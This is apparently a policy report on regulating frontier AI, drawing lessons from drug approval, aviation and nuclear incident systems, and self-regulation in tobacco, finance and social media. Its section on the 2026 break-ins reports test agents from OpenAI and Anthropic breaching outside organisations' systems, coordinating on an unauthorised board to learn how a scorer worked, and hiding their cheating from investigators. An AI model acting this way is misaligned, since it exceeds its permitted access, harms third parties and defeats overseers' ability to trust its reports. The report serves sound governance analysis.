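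The institute also wants developers to prove that their systems work. This demand is most convincing where the person affected didn't choose the system, as when an employer uses AI to screen job applicants. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the software judged them well. The reason for the 1962 law applies less to coding assistants, because a programmer can usually see whether the tool is helping.

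### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Safety cases suit AI better than a fixed list of tests, because nobody has agreed on which tests an AI system should have to pass.

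In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The model might be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls might stop it, it might be trustworthy even though it could do harm, or trusted AI advisers might judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but this argument stops working as models improve. Trustworthiness is much harder to show, for the same reason that a good test result is hard to interpret.

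Wasil and colleagues (2024) call for "affirmative safety", under which developers of high-risk AI must show that its risks stay below set limits. When the evidence is unclear, this rule would stop a company from releasing its model, whereas a rule requiring the regulator to prove danger would allow the release. An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* says the burden of proof is often on the regulator in AI today, whereas the FDA puts it on the developer.

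A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. An AI developer that has released several models without disaster could easily make the same assumption. The regulator needs staff who can find flaws in a safety case, and some of them should have the job of arguing that the system is unsafe.

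### Would approval be too slow, or too friendly to industry?

The analyst Alan al-Qareh told Sky News Arabia that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date within six months. He expects that only the largest companies could afford approval, and that countries that did not require it would pull ahead.

The first objection would be serious if AI approval were as slow as drug approval. But most of the ten years it takes to develop a drug is spent on research and trials, and diseases take time to respond to treatment. AI tests can run in days, and the main American proposals allow a month or two. Delay still does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half. Critics reply that the flow was already falling and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

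Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

On foreign competition, Carpenter and Ezell observe that Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard, when one might have expected American rules to loosen instead. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because European drug companies wanted to sell to Americans, while a government that wants AI for its army does not need the American market.

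Al-Qareh would prefer to make AI companies buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. That could work well for ordinary losses. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* replies that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so the worst risks need rules in advance.

A harder objection to answer is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI Now Institute warns that company fees pay for the FDA's reviews and give companies leverage over the agency, and that staff move between the agency and industry. The institute still thinks approval may be the most powerful point at which to intervene, because companies cooperate most when they need permission to sell. Public funding and published decisions would reduce the problem, but the regulator would still struggle to hire experts, because AI companies can pay them far more.

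### What the law requires in late 2026

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

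The arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. De Mooy argues that developers probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. The White House has kept the review framework secret, so outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass. The arrangement allows a veto without the protections of the FDA's system, which has public rules, a stated decision and a route for appeal.

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they don't need approval to release them. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act will require an assessment before sale, which many companies can do themselves. Those duties begin only in December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). China comes closer to requiring approval. Since 2023, companies there have had to register public AI services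 that could influence opinion and submit them to a security assessment, though officials look largely for forbidden political content.

Several American proposals would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that relies on the National Security Agency (NSA). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft. None of these was law in early December 2026.

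| Proposal | What it would require | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Hashim and colleagues) | A licence before release | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act (Hashim and colleagues) | Evaluations under a new regulator | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| American AI Security Act (MeriTalk) | NSA review for 30 days, or 60 if extended | Usually, until the developer acts on the NSA's advice |
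| Senate draft (Stan) | A duty of care | Yes, if the model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft (Baker Botts) | Risk tests, published safety plans and outside reviews | Only if a federal judge agrees |

Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has opposed most limits on the AI industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier models, but uncertainty about the scope and timing of any law.

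The American AI Security Act would require a fresh review after substantial modifications, which addresses part of what went wrong with the 737 MAX. But a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness, and Kelsey got around it only by repeatedly restarting the review period.

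## Could AI developers learn from accidents as aviation and nuclear power did?

No check before release finds every fault, so aviation also relies on learning from faults that show up later. AI developers could copy much of that system, including an independent accident board and legal protection for people who report mistakes. But in aviation somebody usually knows when something has gone wrong, while AI developers sometimes don't find out until much later. In 2026 AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems during tests, and Anthropic took months to notice some of the break-ins by its own models.

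### How aviation learns

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

In aviation terms, the TWA crash was an accident and the United flight was an incident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database of AI failures, explains the difference with a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them first. Incidents are far more common than accidents, so people can learn from them without waiting for a crash.

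The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect reports of incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and keeps the reports confidential. Few pilots would confess to the agency that can suspend their licences, so the reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone, and the FAA pays for the system without learning who sent them. If the FAA discovers a pilot's mistake some other way, it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported it within ten days, provided the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident.

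The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which it often criticises. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts to help, but the board keeps their lawyers out and writes the conclusions itself. It finds causes and recommends changes but doesn't decide who is legally at fault, and American law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations.

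The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) combines compulsory and voluntary reporting and protects reporters through a "just culture", in which employers and regulators punish recklessness but not honest mistakes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends a just culture for AI too, drawing on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that blame leads organisations to spend money on legal protection instead of safety. The paper also notes that Boeing's culture was poor despite the aviation industry's reputation.

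Other fields haven't adopted incident reporting on their own. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 laboratory workers and 5 aviation workers. Only two of the laboratory workers had a workplace that encouraged reporting, and incidents went unreported if nobody fell ill. The sample is small, but a colleague's mistake could infect these workers, which gives them a stronger reason to want warnings than most programmers have.

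### How much of aviation's safety record is due to reporting?

Flying has become much safer. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published estimates of the risk of death on commercial flights worldwide:

| Period | One death per this many passenger boardings |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
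| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that people attribute much of aviation's progress to shared accident databases. It cites Sean McGregor, who isn't neutral on this because he founded a database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's.

The timing doesn't settle whether incident reporting made flying safer. In the United States, fatal accidents fell from about 40 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than 2 a decade later, before confidential reporting existed. Jet engines, better navigation and flight simulators all helped. Reporting also doesn't guarantee improvement. In a draft of the 2014 regulation, the European Union observed that the rate of fatal accidents had been fairly constant over the previous decade, although a 2003 directive required member states to collect incident reports.

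Individual safety improvements are easier to attribute to accident investigations. After a 1985 crash in Dallas killed 137 people, investigators blamed a sudden change in the wind, and the FAA later required equipment that warns pilots of it. Such crashes then became very rare among American airlines. The equipment prevented them, but the investigators had shown what it needed to do. There are enough cases like this to show that learning from accidents improves safety, though nobody has a convincing estimate of how much of the overall improvement it explains.

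### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

Nuclear power also had a warning that didn't reach the right people. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed it urged colleagues to warn other plants, but the warning didn't go out in time.

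On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted. Reason's *We Need More Three Mile Islands* (2024) reports the official finding that human error made a mechanical fault much worse.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but the utilities feared that one more accident could shut down the whole industry. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own plants. Its inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, visit each plant every couple of years and grade it. Chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, insurers also consider INPO's standards when they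 decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. The chair of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Camacho cites 1998 research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. He also writes that the country hasn't had another nuclear accident. But it has had at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage. The NRC had also tightened its own rules after 1979, so these improvements can't all be credited to INPO.

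Peer pressure worked best when a regulator backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a scathing letter to the board of the plant's owner, and the company's top executives soon left.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are "hostages of one another", as the nuclear utilities were, and should follow the utilities' example. The companies may well fear a disaster at a rival. But most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they couldn't win customers from another that had an accident, and they lost little by sharing what they knew. An AI developer might gain from a competitor's accident as long as the public didn't turn against the whole industry.

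New nuclear companies have been slow to join their own industry's safety programmes, which is a bad sign for the idea that AI developers could learn from accidents as nuclear power did. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. One of the others said it was too early to commit. The new companies have never run a plant, so they haven't seen how INPO improves reliability, and some regard it as red tape.

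### Paying for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents too large for one company to pay for. Owners today buy about $500 million of private insurance for each plant. If damage exceeds that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is around $16 billion. Beyond that, the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. The owner pays even if a supplier caused the accident, and after a serious accident, victims don't have to prove carelessness.

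In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed something similar for AI. Frontier developers would be liable for catastrophes even if nobody proved they had been careless, but only up to a limit, and they would have to carry insurance. He expects insurers to monitor developers and push for stricter rules, as they have with nuclear plants.

The shared payment gives each company a reason to care how the others behave, but in AI it would have to come from very few companies. To match the nuclear fund, five AI developers would each have to promise about $3 billion, which Alphabet could afford more easily than a young company spending its investors' money. Insurers would also have little evidence for setting premiums, because AI has neither a long record of accidents nor an equivalent of INPO to grade developers.

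A limit on liability also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society, but only $16 million to a developer that can lose at most $16 billion. Removing the limit would help less than it seems to, because a bankrupt developer can't pay either. The scheme is a reasonable way to compensate victims of a medium-sized accident, but it can't replace safety rules for the largest ones.

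### Are some accidents inevitable?

Three Mile Island was the central case in the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", so one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Operators on the spot need to improvise to handle the complexity, but tight coupling requires them to follow strict procedures, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity.

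Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley disagreed. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which did dangerous work with few accidents. The staff trained constantly, took small errors seriously and double-checked each other's work. They followed strict routines on a normal day, but in an emergency whoever knew most took charge. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

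Both theories are hard to test. A follower of Perrow can attribute any safe record to luck. The Berkeley group studied only organisations that were already safe, so it couldn't say how many others had the same habits and failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found more support for Perrow's, although there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation.

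For AI, Perrow's theory predicts that agents will keep escaping from test environments, even at careful companies, and that using AI to monitor AI will create new kinds of failure. His remedy would be to loosen the coupling, for instance by requiring approval before agents act on outside systems. The Berkeley view predicts that some developers will have far fewer incidents than others. Comparing developers' incidents per million hours of agent work would be a fair test of the two views, but developers don't publish the necessary figures.

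### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Buie-Moltz (2026) writes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and that OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' probable role on 21 July. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, cites a Reuters report of 29 July that the agents had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

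The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. The tests involved went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

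OpenAI let two outside groups investigate the Hugging Face attack: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. All three organisations published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early accounts had said they were after the test answers. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI take this to mean that the agents wanted to hide their cheating as well as to cheat. METR's correction alone made the outside investigation worthwhile, because an agent that conceals cheating needs different safeguards from one that merely cheats.

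Hundreds of agents interacted in ways nobody planned, and two companies had similar failures, both of which fit Perrow's theory. But OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test, and the activity went unnoticed for days. The Berkeley group would call that ordinary neglect. The theories differ most about what happens at a company that does everything right, and none of these cases involved such a company.

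### What would an aviation-style board have done?

METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's consent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* calls such investigations limited and voluntary, and says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body like the NTSB that could demand documents and testimony. It would investigate any incident that met a preset condition, whether or not the company agreed.

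Such a board could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its records, as airlines must preserve wreckage. It could have asked who approved the test with safeguards off and who was supposed to be watching. It could also have asked every other developer in July to search its own records, as Anthropic did by choice. But it might have taken longer than METR, which published five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report. By then a developer would have replaced the models involved, so preliminary findings would matter more for AI than for aircraft.

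Instead, prosecutors and politicians took the lead. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states to the list of investigators. They warn that talk of "rogue" agents hides managers' decisions and may give the company a defence. An investigation that doesn't assign legal blame need not hide those decisions or excuse the company. The NTSB regularly names management decisions among the causes of a crash, and just culture protects employees who speak up, not the company's reputation.

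### Reporting rules for AI

The table compares the European aviation rule with the main reporting duties for AI.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation regulation | Events that are, or could become, a significant danger | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk uses) | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most urgent cases |
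| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The law firm Freshfields sets out the reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Under the same article, a company must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could hamper a later investigation. This rule will probably have little effect until the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that in May 2026 no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI incident reports, but California also required them.

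The Hugging Face attack exposed gaps in both European and Californian law. OpenAI notified the EU, but GovAI notes that European law doesn't require an independent investigation. Californian officials said the attack didn't meet the threshold in their state's law, under which losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be.

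The AI rules mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, so they would have captured the TWA crash and missed the United flight. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate over whether to require reports of near misses too, which would reveal dangers earlier but could give officials more reports than they can handle. Aviation requires reports of the most dangerous events and makes the rest voluntary. The World Economic Forum suggested a confidential database for AI professionals in *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022), and confidential reporting still looks like the easiest part of aviation's system to copy.

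In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reports that the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues the EU should separate reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. Ansari adds that without separate investigators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. At present the EU wants one system to provide both early detection of risks and accountability, which the European Commission lists together among the aims of Article 73. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance is much weaker than a promise not to use the report against the company.

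Separating accident investigations from lawsuits can make it harder for victims to prove their claims, because an AI developer may hold nearly all the evidence. Airline passengers can usually get the facts of a crash elsewhere. Lawmakers could follow the American aviation rule, which keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of court but lets victims use the facts it gathered. Protection should also depend on prompt reporting, or companies could use it to shield information that others had already discovered.

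### Where AI differs

A faulty part found in one airliner may be in thousands of others, whereas frontier models share fewer parts, change within months, and are used in a wide range of settings. But the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic both began in cybersecurity tests, so a lesson about isolating tests could have helped both companies even though their models differ. An AI board would probably find more lessons to share in how companies test and supervise models than in the models themselves.

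Trade secrets are a greater obstacle. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that a company that shares an incident suffers the bad publicity, while everyone benefits. In computer security, according to *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019), governments required companies to report breaches, but companies had too little incentive to take part, and the schemes usually didn't produce public findings. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests protecting privacy by replacing written accounts with broad categories. That would make reports safer to share but much less useful, since Anthropic wouldn't have known what to look for from a category such as "unauthorised access".

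Unlike a flight recorder, an AI agent may try to mislead investigators. The agents in the Hugging Face attack "took steps to hide their behavior", as Arnold and Llerena put it, so investigators can't simply trust a model's account of what it did. Confidential reporting systems would also leave out near misses that staff never noticed. A less famous aviation practice may be a better model. Many airlines routinely run the recorded data from ordinary flights through software that looks for problems, such as an approach that was too fast, whether or not the pilot reported them. Anthropic searched its old tests in much the same way. AI developers would have to keep the records where the agents couldn't alter them, and run some checks that the agents couldn't predict.

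## What do tobacco, finance and social media suggest about self-regulation?

Companies that train frontier models do most of the safety testing themselves, and they usually choose the outsiders who do the rest. People who distrust this arrangement mostly cite tobacco and social media. Finance is a better guide because its private overseers have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so we can compare the successes with the failures.

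### What the tobacco companies knew

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical research for his employer and found that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954, most of the large American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying there was no proof of such a link and promising to pay for research. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

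Tobacco companies paid for research, which helped them prolong doubt about the dangers of smoking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes one executive's statement that "Doubt is our product". The companies' joint research body spent roughly $300 million over about forty years, much of it on respectable studies of cancer in general that didn't test whether cigarettes were dangerous. While the studies continued, the companies could say that scientists were still looking for the answer.

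The same report describes how the companies lobbied to limit the warning on American cigarette packs to a single line. They also opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rule took effect in 1966 and overrode stronger state rules.

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s, but for about four decades the companies paid them no damages. In 1994 Merrell Williams, who had worked for a law firm representing the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, leaked thousands of pages of documents he had secretly copied. States then sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, and Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the states, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

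### Do AI companies behave like tobacco companies?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies did. They looked at AI researchers on the computer science faculties of four leading universities. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that such money improves a company's image and influences which questions academics ask.

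This shows that the funding is common, but not that it has changed anyone's conclusions. Tobacco research offers direct evidence that it did. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. Someone could run the same test on papers about AI safety, but it would miss any effect of funding on the choice of topic. That effect may matter more in AI, because many academics can't study large models without a company's computers.

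The most obvious difference is that AI executives warn the public about their own products. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By contrast, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath in 1994 that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. The California report says it doesn't mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

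But a general warning about future AI does a company little harm, and may even advertise how powerful its models are. The tobacco companies hid specific evidence about a product already on sale. So a fair comparison would look at whether AI companies publish results that could delay a launch or embarrass them. The record is mixed. Anthropic itself announced its models' break-ins, after searching its own records. But until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

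AI companies would also find it harder than tobacco companies did to hide ordinary faults, because anyone can test a public model, whereas lung cancer takes decades to appear. Public testing doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The tobacco case proves that an industry can hide evidence of serious harm for decades. It also shows why a company would do so, since any company with private evidence that its profitable product is harmful has a reason to keep quiet, whatever its executives are like. The case can't show how often companies hide such evidence, because people cite it for how bad it was.

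### When the seller pays for the rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began selling its ratings to investors in 1909. Around 1970 the agencies started charging bond issuers instead, possibly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied the change as a natural experiment in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

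The agencies did much more damage in the years before 2008. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments. Some claims took the first losses, which protected the rest, so the agencies gave the rest their top rating, AAA. This was reasonable only if large numbers of borrowers didn't default at once, but they did when house prices fell across the country. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

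Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without a disaster on this scale. The economist Lawrence White notes that thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so an agency could risk losing one of them, but a handful of banks brought in most of the mortgage business. Banks could also shop around for the agency that offered the best rating. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI audits could go wrong in the same way. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so it looks more like the mortgage market than the ordinary bond market.

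Shopping around can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent (an invented example). If a developer hires three of them and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that it can show the public a pass is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

A rule that developers must disclose every evaluation they commission would remove most of this advantage.

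Even a credit rating agency with no conflict of interest could have underestimated the risk of mortgage-backed securities, because the agencies' models relied on data from years without a large national fall in house prices. AI evaluators have even less data on the disasters they are trying to predict.

### Company auditors and stock exchanges

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the previous year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. At the time, the big accounting firms reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review weeks after Enron went bankrupt.

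In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, with the power to fine or ban them. Congress also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required independent directors, instead of managers, to choose the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

These rules seem to have helped. Some foreign governments didn't allow the new board's inspectors in, so in a 2016 study the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who faced inspection with auditors who didn't. Those who faced inspection were more willing to report that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Even so, in its 2024 inspections the board found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it examined, though it tends to pick risky ones.

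American stock exchanges have regulated their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since 1934. An exchange writes rules and punishes brokers who break them, while the SEC approves the rules and can step in. William Douglas, an early head of the SEC, compared that power to a loaded shotgun behind the door.

Self-regulation can fail even with a supervisor in the background. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found in trading records that dealers in most of the largest Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' own association was supposed to police them, but it had missed the practice, and outsiders with good data caught it.

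The best evidence on how to organise private audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that these auditors reported only 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for one major pollutant, when the true share was 59 percent. The researchers also ran a randomised trial. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

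### What private oversight has needed

Private oversight has worked better when more of these conditions held:

1. The company doesn't choose its inspector or influence what the inspector earns.
2. The inspector has a right to the information it needs, and outsiders can check the results.
3. The standard comes from someone other than the company.
4. A public authority checks the inspector's work and can punish both the inspector and the company.

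Company audits since 2002 meet the last three conditions fairly well but only part of the first. Nuclear operators wrote their own standards, but their institute had little effect on its worst plant until the public regulator shut the plant down. So no single condition is essential, except perhaps that somebody outside the industry can punish it. The first condition matters more when the inspector has few possible clients and mistakes take a long time to show, as was the case with mortgage securities before 2008 and is the case with AI.

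### Did rules for social media come too late?

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's AI law, argued that lawmakers couldn't repeat their minimal approach to social media, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Whether that approach was a mistake depends on the harm in question, because people learned about different harms at different times.

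Myanmar is a strong example of self-regulation failing. By 2014, local activists and researchers were warning Facebook that people were using it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, but few outsiders could make the company respond. From 2017, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. In 2018, Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

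The evidence on teenagers' mental health is much less clear. In 2021, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked documents that included a 2019 slide saying Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook, which owns Instagram, replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The research also asked girls what they thought was affecting them, and their answers are weak evidence of cause.

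Larger studies disagree about how much harm social media does. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, although a small average effect could hide serious harm to a few. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived, by about a fifth as much as when a person loses a job. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

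A lawmaker in 2010 couldn't have known what Braghieri and colleagues found twelve years later, and we still don't know how much a strict law would have helped. With tobacco, by contrast, good evidence existed by the 1950s, and the companies paid to obscure it. But a lawmaker in 2010 could have required platforms to let independent researchers study their data, which would have been useful whether or not the platforms turned out to be harmful. American law also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, which made it harder to obtain internal documents through the courts than it had been with tobacco.

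The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the same dilemma for AI. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to harm. It presents California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, as a way to gather evidence by making developers disclose how they manage risks. Requiring disclosure is the more defensible lesson from social media, though Myanmar shows that disclosure helps only if someone acts on it.

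### Who oversees AI companies in late 2026?

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves.

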